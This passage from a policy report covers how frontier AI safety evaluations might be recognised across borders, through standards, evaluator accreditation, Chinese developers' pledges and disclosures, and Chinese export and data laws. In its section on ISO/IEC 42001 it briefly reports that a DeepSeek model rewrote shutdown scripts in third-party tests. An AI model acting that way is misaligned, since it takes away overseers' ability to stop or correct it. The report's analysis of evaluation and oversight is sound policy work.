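The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to control its AI work. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, whose auditors examine records and interview staff. The certificate normally lasts three years, with annual checks. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one.

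China adopted the same text in 2024 as GB/T 45081, a recommended national standard. Mandatory standards, such as the 2025 one on labelling AI-generated content, have the prefix GB without the T. Chinese and American developers can therefore follow the same rules for managing AI, even though the two countries' rules on content differ.

China and Western countries already have a way to recognise each other's checks on certifiers and testing laboratories. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and CNAS in China, carry out these checks. UKAS and CNAS both belong to international arrangements whose members treat each other's accreditations as equivalent in the fields covered. A regulator can still refuse a certificate from an accredited certifier, but it would not have to investigate that certifier from scratch.

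An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation rather than the models it releases. Wasi and colleagues point out that ISO 27001, the older information-security standard, governs how a company works, whereas an AI model can behave differently when given a prompt that nobody tried at certification. A developer could follow every procedure and still release a model that rewrites shutdown scripts, as DeepSeek's V4 Pro did in Concordia AI's tests. The auditor would check that someone had assessed the risk and recorded a decision, but wouldn't repeat the test. The certificate therefore gives a foreign authority reason to expect that the test records exist, but it can't replace them.

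A standard for the tests themselves would help more. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) found that no quality standards existed for evaluations of general-purpose models, and proposed four requirements. Roughly, a result should be correct for the set-up tested (internal validity), hold outside it (external validity) and come out the same for another team (reproducibility), and other people should be able to use the test elsewhere (portability). SC 42 has since been working on a series of standards for testing AI.

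### The EU's presumption of conformity

EU law can give a standard much more force. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard for a particular law. If the Commission then cites that standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity. This means that a regulator treats the product as compliant unless someone shows otherwise, as Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) explains for a different law. Foreign companies can use the presumption too.

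The first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. The Commission announced its publication in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) says the standard gives providers of high-risk AI systems a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which requires them to have a quality management system. A high-risk system is an application in a sensitive field, such as recruitment or medical devices. A company that turned Alibaba's open model into a diagnostic product for the hospital in Lyon could use EN 18286, but Alibaba could not use it to show that the underlying model is safe.

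An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring the same presumption. European drafters wrote a separate standard because ISO/IEC 42001 starts from an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act concerns risks to people's health, safety and rights. A Chinese company with the ISO certificate could reuse many of its procedures, but it would also have to meet the European requirements that the ISO standard does not cover.

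The other standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to allow time for the standards to be finished, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products.

Standards for general-purpose models are further behind. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Code as a bridge until the EU adopts harmonised standards. Signing the Code does not bring a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards. A Chinese developer therefore currently has no standard it could follow to make the AI Office presume that its frontier model complies with the Act.

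### Which evaluators an authority would trust

The Code of Practice generally requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, with exceptions including for a company that has searched properly and found none. The AI Office therefore needs a way to decide which evaluators are qualified and independent. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office sent model providers its first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026, on subjects including external evaluations.

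The AI Office is developing a scoring system for evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July. Evaluators should know the risk area, have the skills to test for it, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants liked the proposal overall but raised concerns, and they suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office says the October report gives its current view, which may change.

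The AI Office selected Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for this workshop. This matters because it allowed a Beijing organisation to comment on European criteria while they were still open, but it did not accredit Concordia AI. In its *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, the European Commission asked for experience in evaluating models, a record of influential work on AI governance, or both, but did not make independence a condition of selection. The workshop also did not cover the requirements for experts whom the Commission may appoint to run its own evaluations.

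Concordia's report on V4 Pro is a good test of the proposed criteria. Concordia would probably do well on skills, and DeepSeek had no control over the tests, which removes much of the concern about managerial and operational influence. Financial influence is harder to judge. The fixed fee gave Concordia no direct reward for a favorable report, but an authority would also want to know how much of Concordia's income comes from DeepSeek and whether it hopes for more work from the company.

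American evaluators have the same problem. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the conditions' check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that the conditions cannot deal with future access. An evaluator who will need the company's permission next year has a reason to be lenient this year. This objection applies equally to Concordia.

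Accreditation could reduce the problem if the authority did more than approve a list of evaluators. Interface, a European think tank, proposed an accreditation scheme run by the AI Office, with third-party assessment as the default and an exemption only if a four-week search finds no qualified assessor. Under such a scheme, DeepSeek could still pick the accredited evaluator it expected to be most lenient. The AI Office could prevent this by assigning the evaluator, but it would need some way to make DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, cooperate.

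### Embedded evaluators and Chinese inspectors

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November defines embedded evaluation as giving qualified outsiders "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. These evaluators could examine a model before release and watch how the company responds to bad results, which a team that only sends prompts through an interface can't do.

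Chinese officials already have inspection powers, but Poe Zhao wrote in The Indian Express that these differ mainly in who gets access and when. Regulators can examine training data, algorithms and risks before a public launch, but no current rule gives an independent outsider a continuing role inside a Chinese laboratory. TC260's latest framework is only guidance, so it creates no right of access. The EU has a third arrangement, in which officials can bring in experts they choose.

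| | Embedded evaluators, as proposed | Chinese inspection powers | EU AI Office powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | An outside organisation, so far chosen by the company | Government regulators | Commission staff or independent experts whom the Commission appoints |
| When | Continuously, including during training | Before a public launch and during later inspections | When documents are insufficient or a systemic risk needs investigation |
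| What they can see | Internal models, systems, staff and documents | Training data, annotation, algorithms and assessment results | Documents, then the model itself |
| To whom they report | The public in principle, within the terms of a contract | The regulator, with no general duty to publish | The Commission |
| Basis | Voluntary agreement | Binding rules on public services | The AI Act |

Reporting has caused the most trouble. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, although Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide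 what to publish but reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

Companies have secrets to protect, and an evaluator who moved to a rival could take some along, but a redaction can remove what a foreign institute needs. If a published report gives a low cyber score but redacts the tools and the token budget, nobody abroad can compare the score with another result. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for editorial control, several evaluation organisations in each company, and openness about methods and access. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. The AI Office plans a workshop in January 2027 on who should grade embedded evaluators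 and how reports should show what the company removed.

Even with complete access, evaluators couldn't answer every question. Researchers told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that tests often fail to predict how systems behave outside the test setting, and that results are less reliable for groups of agents than for single models.

Embedded evaluation has more potential for cross-border use than Chinese inspection, because an evaluator could publish a report for outsiders, while a regulator normally keeps its files private. Chinese and American developers are both unlikely to let an organisation from the other country work inside their laboratories, so domestic evaluators are more realistic. Accreditation or recognition of these evaluators would have to give foreign authorities a reason to trust organisations they did not choose.

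### Mutual recognition and the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of IT products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. The maker writes a document listing the product's exact version and security functions. A licensed laboratory tests the product against this document, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Under a 1998 arrangement, other member countries accept the certificate without repeating the evaluation.

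About 30 countries belong, including the United States, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Some only accept certificates, while others also issue them once existing members have examined their certification bodies. Members trust one another's certificates because they have inspected the specific bodies that issue them.

Recognition is quite limited. The Common Criteria have seven levels of evaluation, and since 2014 the arrangement has generally covered only the lowest two. It covers levels up to the fourth when members have jointly written the requirements for a type of product. A member can refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with its laws, or if the product would protect classified information. The arrangement is not legally binding.

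China is not a member of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Its national standard GB/T 18336 follows the text of the Common Criteria, so laboratories in Beijing and Virginia can test the same firewall against essentially the same requirements, but neither government has to accept the other's certificate. Sharing a standard was easier than agreeing to recognize certificates, which the two countries still have not done after more than two decades.

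The analogy with frontier AI is weakest in the purpose of the tests. A Common Criteria laboratory mostly checks that a product does what its maker claims, such as encrypting a file. Frontier model testers often look for abilities that nobody intended, and failing to find one doesn't prove that it is absent. A recognised certificate could confirm that an approved team ran agreed tests and got certain scores, but it shouldn't certify that the model is safe.

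Another problem is that models change. A Common Criteria certificate covers one version in one configuration, and a developer may alter a hosted model within weeks. Open-weight models suit this kind of certificate better, because two institutes can confirm that they hold the same file. In this respect, models from China would be easier to certify than the leading American ones. The certificate would not cover a retrained copy.

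Civil aviation offers a precedent that includes China, which has safety agreements with both the United States and the EU. Under these agreements, each authority can rely on part of the other's work when it approves an aircraft, but it still makes its own decisions. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, two days before the American regulator did, and European officials ran their own lengthy review of China's C919 airliner after Chinese officials certified it in 2022. This kind of recognition shortens the checks on a foreign product, and may be a better model for AI than automatic acceptance.

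Article 39 of the AI Act allows for mutual recognition by letting assessment bodies in a non-EU country do the work of European ones if the EU has an agreement with that country. The EU has recognition agreements for other products with the United States and Japan, among others, but not with China. Even with an agreement, a Chinese laboratory couldn't use Article 39 to certify a frontier model, because the article covers only high-risk systems.

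A first agreement on frontier models could be much narrower. Two institutes could accept each other's results on one cyber test, run on identical weights with a fixed budget and full logs. Each would keep the right to repeat a sample of the runs, and could leave the agreement if the results didn't match. Neither would have to accept the other's decision about whether to allow the model.

### Slow committees and large firms

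Critics say standards bodies work too slowly for AI, and the figures support this. European standards take about six years on average, and reforms the Commission proposed in October 2026 would cut this to four, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani* (2026). Even on the four-year timetable, a capability that was new when drafting began would have been free to download for years by the time the standard appeared, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to nine months. Faveri and colleagues want certification and assurance to link different regimes, but their roadmap for governments does not reach cross-border integration until the fourth and fifth years.

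One reply is to release standards in pieces. The Commission's proposal would let companies use some interim results to show conformity before a standard is complete. Wasi and colleagues want modular protocols with version numbers, so that a committee could replace one part without reopening the rest. Neither would make a committee quick enough to set a threshold for hacking ability, but both could work for things that change slowly, such as definitions, the contents of a test report and evaluators' qualifications. Testing institutes could then update the tasks and thresholds every few months in separate documents.

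The number of standards is also a constraint. Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. A developer with that many to choose from can pick the ones it already meets. Chin and colleagues urge standards bodies to avoid duplication.

The other complaint is that large firms dominate the committees. Wasi and colleagues warn that established companies can turn standards into trade barriers by tying them to their own tools or setting costs that smaller firms can't afford. SC 42 limits large firms' influence by giving each country one vote, but drafting takes months of expert time, which large companies are able to donate. Industry also funds research on interoperability. Google's philanthropic arm funded the work of Faveri and colleagues, just as SenseTime funded the UN study.

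European officials have acknowledged part of the problem. In November, the European Ombudsman called for the standards organisations to work more openly (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission's October proposal would strengthen those organisations' duties to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities. The European Parliament and the member states still have to consider the proposal, and it would be of limited use to charities that can't pay someone to take part.

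Excluding large developers from test design would be unwise, because they hold most of the test data and know where tests fail. The greater risk for safety is that companies from both countries agree on tests that all their models already pass. Public institutes are better placed to write the tests for severe risks, since they have no model to sell. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart already do this work, and institutions within CnAISDA could do it in China. Companies could then comment on the drafts without having the final say on what counts as a pass.

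## What Chinese developers promise and publish

Chinese AI developers have signed broad safety pledges but published few test results. In late 2026, several began to restrict the models they release. A foreign authority can hold a company to a pledge and compare a published result with its own tests. Removing a dangerous skill from a model may make people abroad safer even if the company publishes nothing about it.

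### The commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu, now Z.ai, was the only Chinese one. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). Singer doesn't think their absence necessarily showed a lack of interest. Two Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later.

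In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed a separate text, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. An industry alliance led the effort, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced it. Singer believes the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because they share many promises and sometimes the same wording.

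| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks before release and, where appropriate, during training | Attack the company's own models to find severe threats |
| Thresholds | Define when a severe risk becomes intolerable | No equivalent |
| Crossing a threshold | Follow a set procedure; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model | No equivalent |
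| Organisation | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Build internal structures to manage safety and security |
| Data and systems | Protect unreleased weights from theft | More detailed promises on data and critical infrastructure |
| Open-source releases | No specific clause | Adopt appropriate safety measures |
| Openness | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Disclose models' capabilities and limitations |
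| Research | Study the risks of frontier models | Study the risks of frontier models |

The most important omission from the Chinese text is the level of risk that should stop a release. A signatory could find that its new model can help a novice make a pathogen, and release it anyway without breaking its promise to test. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to show it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

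The Chinese text is better on open models, which the Seoul text hardly addresses. But the word "appropriate" lets each company choose its own measures.

Neither text is legally binding, but Singer takes the Chinese one seriously because the alliance's recommendations and an industry pledge from 2019 and 2020 formed the basis of China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Two years after the 2024 commitments, there are still no similar rules for the most severe risks.

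As of 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, Z.ai had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). MiniMax and 01.AI were not among the 12 companies with published frameworks that METR, an American testing group, listed in December 2025.

Western signatories have broken promises too. The French company Mistral signed in Seoul, but the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, is still asking it for a full framework. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. DeepSeek did not sign in Seoul, but its December 2026 policy comes closer to meeting the Seoul commitments than anything Z.ai had published by June.

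### What the disclosure counts measure

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by the nine leading Chinese companies in this report's opening table. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) gives the main figures, citing Reuters.

| Finding | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
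| Published safety result that matches the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably had some safety information that the researchers couldn't match to a particular model.

Twenty-two of the 31 results came out after launch. A developer can still respond to a late result by adding a filter to a hosted model or withdrawing it, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

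Counting every release equally gives a lot of weight to minor models. Suppose a company releases one flagship and 19 small or specialised versions in a year, and publishes thorough tests of the flagship alone. Even if almost everyone used the flagship, the company would score 5%, the same as a rival with as many releases that published results only for a small translation model. The count also starts in 2021, so it includes models released before the December 2024 pledge, many of them too weak to help an attacker much. A yearly count of flagships would better reflect current practice.

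Companies may have privately tested the 813 models they released without publishing test results. Any company that launched a public chatbot in China after the 2023 rules took effect almost certainly had to test it first. A private test can help the company decide whether to release a model, but an institute in London or Paris can't compare the results with those of other tests. Low disclosure therefore hinders interoperability even if the companies test carefully.

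Concordia AI's figures look much better, with five of ten leading Chinese companies reporting safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026. The two are compatible because Concordia counted companies and SemiAnalysis counted releases. SemiAnalysis's nine companies released an average of about 95 models each, so a company that published one evaluation would count fully in Concordia's figure but raise its own share in SemiAnalysis's by only about one percentage point.

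SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so its 3.6% figure does not show that they disclose less than American companies. Making that comparison would require counting American releases by the same rules, including minor models.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index compares nine companies from several countries on 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents and a company survey. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded the companies in each domain from A to F against absolute standards, deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

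| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | D |
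| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

The two remaining domains are existential safety, where all three Chinese companies got an F, and governance, where Alibaba got a D- and the other two got an F.

The three Chinese companies scored 0.74 on average and the five American ones 1.78. But Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than xAI and Mistral, so a company's nationality doesn't reliably predict its score. The institute calls inadequate safety a global problem. All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, the domain that matters most to a foreign institute looking for results to compare. It covers dangerous-capability tests and outside testing before release.

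Small differences in the scores mean little. The panel's individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed, and the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba could come from one reviewer grading slightly differently. Companies that answered the survey could also supply evidence that wasn't public. Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

The previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), gave Z.ai and DeepSeek each a D, based on evidence up to 8 November 2025. Both grades fell in 2026, but the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so the drop doesn't prove that the companies' practices got worse. It suggests that neither had improved enough by June to impress the panel. The 2026 grades came too early to reflect the changes that autumn.

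### What compliance with Chinese rules can show

Chinese companies can object that Western indices leave out much of their safety work because the companies do it for a domestic regulator rather than for the public.

Chinese developers have some grounds to complain about the choice of indicators. Five of the 37 cover voluntary initiatives: the G7's reporting process, the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, the institute's own survey and a 2025 statement on superintelligence. None covers the Chinese commitments of December 2024.

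Correcting for this would not change the results much, though. If the panel raised Alibaba and Z.ai from a D to a B for information sharing, and the six domains count about equally, each company's overall score would rise by a third of a point to about 1.2, still below Meta's.

The companies have a stronger argument about China's binding rules, because an index that relies on published documents can miss the tests they must run for the CAC before launching a public chatbot. The grades partly fit this explanation. Z.ai and Alibaba did best on current harms, where each got a C- and Meta got a D-. This domain includes content safety and watermarking, which Chinese rules also cover.

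However, compliance can't make up for the F in risk assessment, because the CAC's tests are mainly about content. The companies may also have tested for dangerous capabilities, but a CAC filing isn't evidence that they did. The index already gives some credit for domestic regulation, and the institute says the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect the rules they work under rather than their own safety leadership.

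CAICT runs a voluntary AI safety testing scheme whose results outsiders can read. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), companies could register their models for tests in June and July 2026, and CAICT would then issue certificates and publicise the results. CAICT published its first safety evaluations in April 2024, and ChinAI's *Abandoned?* later checked whether CAICT and two other Chinese groups had kept their benchmarks up to date. The 2026 round suggests that CAICT has continued its evaluations. A company with a good result could give foreign authorities its certificate along with the test questions and settings, which would be more useful to them than proof of a CAC filing.

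### Moonshot's restricted model

When CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated network, according to CAISI. Three months later Moonshot took a different approach with K3.1 Pro, removing cyber data from the training material and from the exercises for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

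Nobody outside the company had verified the drop from 90.5% to 81% on its internal hacking test, and the restricted model was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

Moonshot also compared the model with its rivals. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from 5 November, includes these scores on three cyber tests:

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Moonshot's internal test |
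|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 34.5 | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 30.4 | Not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not given | Not given | 85.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |

The restrictions lowered K3.1 Pro's score on the internal test from above DeepSeek's model to below it. K3.1 Pro trails all three American models on ExploitBench, so Moonshot kept to its stated aim, but it beats GLM-5.3 by 20 points. If no other open-weight model did better, Moonshot gave downloaders a stronger hacking tool than they had before, though not one stronger than the best hosted models. DeepSeek's rules would put such a model at L2.

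The training method probably explains why so much of the skill remains. IT之家 reports that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by giving K3 a large amount of further training. Filtering the new training data can stop the model from learning more about hacking, but it doesn't remove what K3 had already learned. K3's weights have also been public since the summer, so a capable attacker could train the older model on hacking material.

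The model's size provides some protection. Its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, which is far too much for an ordinary computer. This rules out most amateurs, but a criminal group could rent the hardware.

K3 and K3.1 Pro both had a delay between their hosted launch and the release of their weights, so the delay for K3.1 Pro does not by itself indicate a new precaution. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI said it was using K3's delay to settle technical details with hosting companies and open-source maintainers.

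### Tencent, Z.ai and Alibaba

Tencent changed how it releases model weights between August and November. It published the weights of Hy4 Preview on launch day, explaining in the model card, *Hy4 Preview*, that it preferred to release early and hear about problems. When it launched the full Hy4 on 4 November, it withheld the weights and promised to publish them later with a report on its safety tests, according to Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*.

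Tencent trained Hy4 on defensive cyber work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Defensive and offensive work overlap, because attackers also need to find flaws. Tencent's own specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software, and they concluded that it couldn't make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier.

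Tencent's 81-page system card for Hy4 includes third-party evaluations. Those evaluations are more useful to a foreign authority than the internal findings, as long as the card names the evaluators and gives the model version, tools and budgets. To repeat the biology test, for example, an authority would need to know whether the testers tried to get around the model's refusals.

In October, Tencent also disclosed a problem with agents it was using to test other companies' models. Researchers said agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Alibaba's map service. Tencent said that its own Hunyuan models were not responsible and that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting, but it promised to tighten controls on agents' internet access.

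Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. A staged release lets a developer see how people use a model while the developer can still change or withdraw it, but this is useful only if the developer is prepared to stop. An outsider would want to know what result would have made Z.ai cancel the next stage.

Alibaba's Qwen team works on safeguards in the models themselves, and Alibaba's security team adds a second layer. The Future of Life Institute found Alibaba more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. In September 2025 Alibaba published Qwen3Guard, a family of filter models that people can run alongside their own copy of a chatbot. The hospital in Lyon could use one to replace some of the protection that a hosted service provides. But Qwen3Guard mainly screens for harmful content, such as violence, self-harm and politically sensitive topics, so it wouldn't replace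 a specialised monitor for cyberattacks.

Keeping Qwen4-Max closed gives Alibaba more control over misuse, but it is weak evidence of a new concern for safety. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to make customers pay for its best model, and Qwen3-Max was closed too.

### Whether the change will last

The autumn changes came from companies that build some of China's strongest open models, and affected the models as well as the paperwork. Moonshot accepted a lower score on a test where developers usually want a high one, which is better evidence of commitment than a signature from 2024.

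Tencent's next release is less encouraging. On 17 November, 13 days after Hy4, the company launched a smaller model called Hy4 flash. The announcement, Tencent (2026), gives prices, speeds, results on office tasks and a satisfaction survey of 85 employees, but no safety results. Tencent plans to publish this model's weights too.

Hy4 flash also shows why a disclosure count should include minor models, even if they should count for less than flagships. Tencent says Hy4 flash slightly outperforms Hy4 Preview, the much larger model from August, at a thirteenth of the cost per task. A company that tests only its flagships could therefore release a cheap model as capable as a recent flagship without telling anyone what harm people could do with it. Tencent may have tested Hy4 flash privately, or may publish results with the weights, but at launch it either did not have results ready or chose not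 to mention them.

On this evidence, late 2026 seems to have brought a few promising cases but not yet a lasting change. Moonshot has restricted one model, and Tencent has documented one. DeepSeek has commissioned one outside assessment and published a policy that it has yet to apply to a major release. The evidence of lasting change would be much stronger if, on or before the launch of its next flagship model, each company published test results for the exact version released, including unfavorable ones.

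The companies may soon have a legal reason to continue. In October, China proposed rules that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict the export of AI tools for finding software flaws, according to The Indian Express. If the final rules covered open weights, a developer that published an unrestricted hacking model could break Chinese law as well as its own policy.

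## What constrains Chinese developers at home

Chinese law doesn't forbid developers to work on safety with a foreign institute, but it controls much of what the institute might ask for, including unpublished weights, users' data and details of unfixed software flaws. Some of the rules are so vague that a careful company would ask an official before answering a request, though test scores are the easiest thing to share.

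| Rules | What they require | Test result | Security flaw | Model weights | Incident report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law | Classified material stays in China unless officials approve | Only from classified work | Only in a classified system | Only if trained on classified material | Only if a classified system was involved |
| Data Security Law and data export rules | Official checks before important data, or much personal data, goes abroad | Only if logs contain such data | Rarely | Not directly | If it includes users' data |
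| Counter-Espionage Law | No illegal supply of material on national security and interests to foreigners | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Vulnerability rules of 2021 | Tell the industry ministry within two days; don't give undisclosed flaws to most foreigners | If it reveals such a flaw | Yes, in software | No | If it reveals such a flaw |
| Technology export rules | Register or get a licence before transferring listed technology | Scores, no; training methods, possibly | Not usually | Yes, if unpublished and above a threshold | No |
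| Investment rules | Official review of some foreign deals | No | No | If a sale would move them abroad | No |

### Secrets, data and espionage

The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers information affecting national security or national interests that officials have classified by a set procedure. A private company's test records would seldom qualify, but they might if the company had adapted a model for the army. In that case, the company could not in practice send them abroad.

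The Data Security Law matters more often. It gives special protection to "important data", which the CAC broadly defines as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A company must pass a CAC security assessment before sending such data abroad. Rules from March 2024 narrowed this duty. A company need not treat data as important unless an authority has told it to or has published a list that includes the data. The rules also exempt data that comes from academic cooperation if it contains no personal information or important data.

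A developer should therefore be able to send logs of a model answering invented test questions out of China freely, but may not be able to do the same with logs of real conversations. A company that exports sensitive personal information on 10,000 or more people in a year needs a security assessment. For fewer people, it normally needs a standard contract or a certificate.

The CAC may already be applying these rules to two developers. It began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot in September 2026, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Anthropic, which competes with both companies, had alleged that they secretly passed their users' requests to its Claude models. Some requests contained police data and others footage from cameras near military sites, according to Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China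 Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*. CAC officials interviewed executives and staff at both companies' offices, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*. The reports of the investigation rely on unnamed sources, but a compliance officer at either company would now check any log very carefully before sending it to London.

The Counter-Espionage Law is the hardest law to plan around. Since its 2023 revision, it has covered illegally giving a foreign organisation documents or data related to national security and interests, even if the material is unclassified. The law doesn't define "national security and interests" or exempt safety research, so it could plausibly cover a report on how well a model can attack power grids.

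### Security flaws go to the ministry first

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products date from September 2021. Article 7 requires a product's maker to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. Article 9 forbids people who find flaws from sharing undisclosed ones with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

The rules cover hardware and software but don't mention how an AI model behaves. They would apply to a flaw in the program that loads a model, but might not apply to a prompt that gets the model to ignore its refusal training. A company that guessed wrong could miss the two-day deadline.

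In 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used around the world, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The rules allow this, but the company didn't promptly tell the ministry as well, so the ministry suspended it for six months from a partnership for sharing threat information.

The ban in Article 9 also affects test logs. A strong model can find real flaws during a hacking test, so its logs may describe an unfixed flaw in an American browser. The Chinese company could send that part of the logs to the browser's maker but not to a British testing institute. The institute may also be wary of reporting software flaws to a Chinese company, because any it reports should reach the Chinese government within two days, perhaps before anyone has fixed them.

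### Weights and the draft export list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. The additions include hacking tools and the core technology of large models. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains that a model is covered if it reaches any of three thresholds: 10^26 FLOP of computation, 2 trillion parameters, or a world-leading level of capability. The firm's examples of core technology include weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, and methods for training a model or running it faster, but not test scores.

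The draft would also ban the export of models trained on China's most sensitive "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", with some exceptions. The law firm points out that these rules could apply even if the data never leaves China.

Whether a company needs an export licence depends on how the technology moves abroad as well as what it is. In answers reproduced by IT之家, the Commerce Ministry said that foreign customers could use a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface without the company needing a licence. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export. The ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards, but did not mention safety testing. A foreign institute could therefore test a restricted model through its interface.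 If the institute wanted an unpublished copy on its own machines, the company would have to argue that the test was joint research or apply for an ordinary licence.

The ministries took comments on the draft list until 15 November, and the final list may differ. But a temporary requirement to register exports of the listed technologies began on 16 October. 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) explains that the exporter must name the recipient, the country, the technology, its purpose and the expected price.

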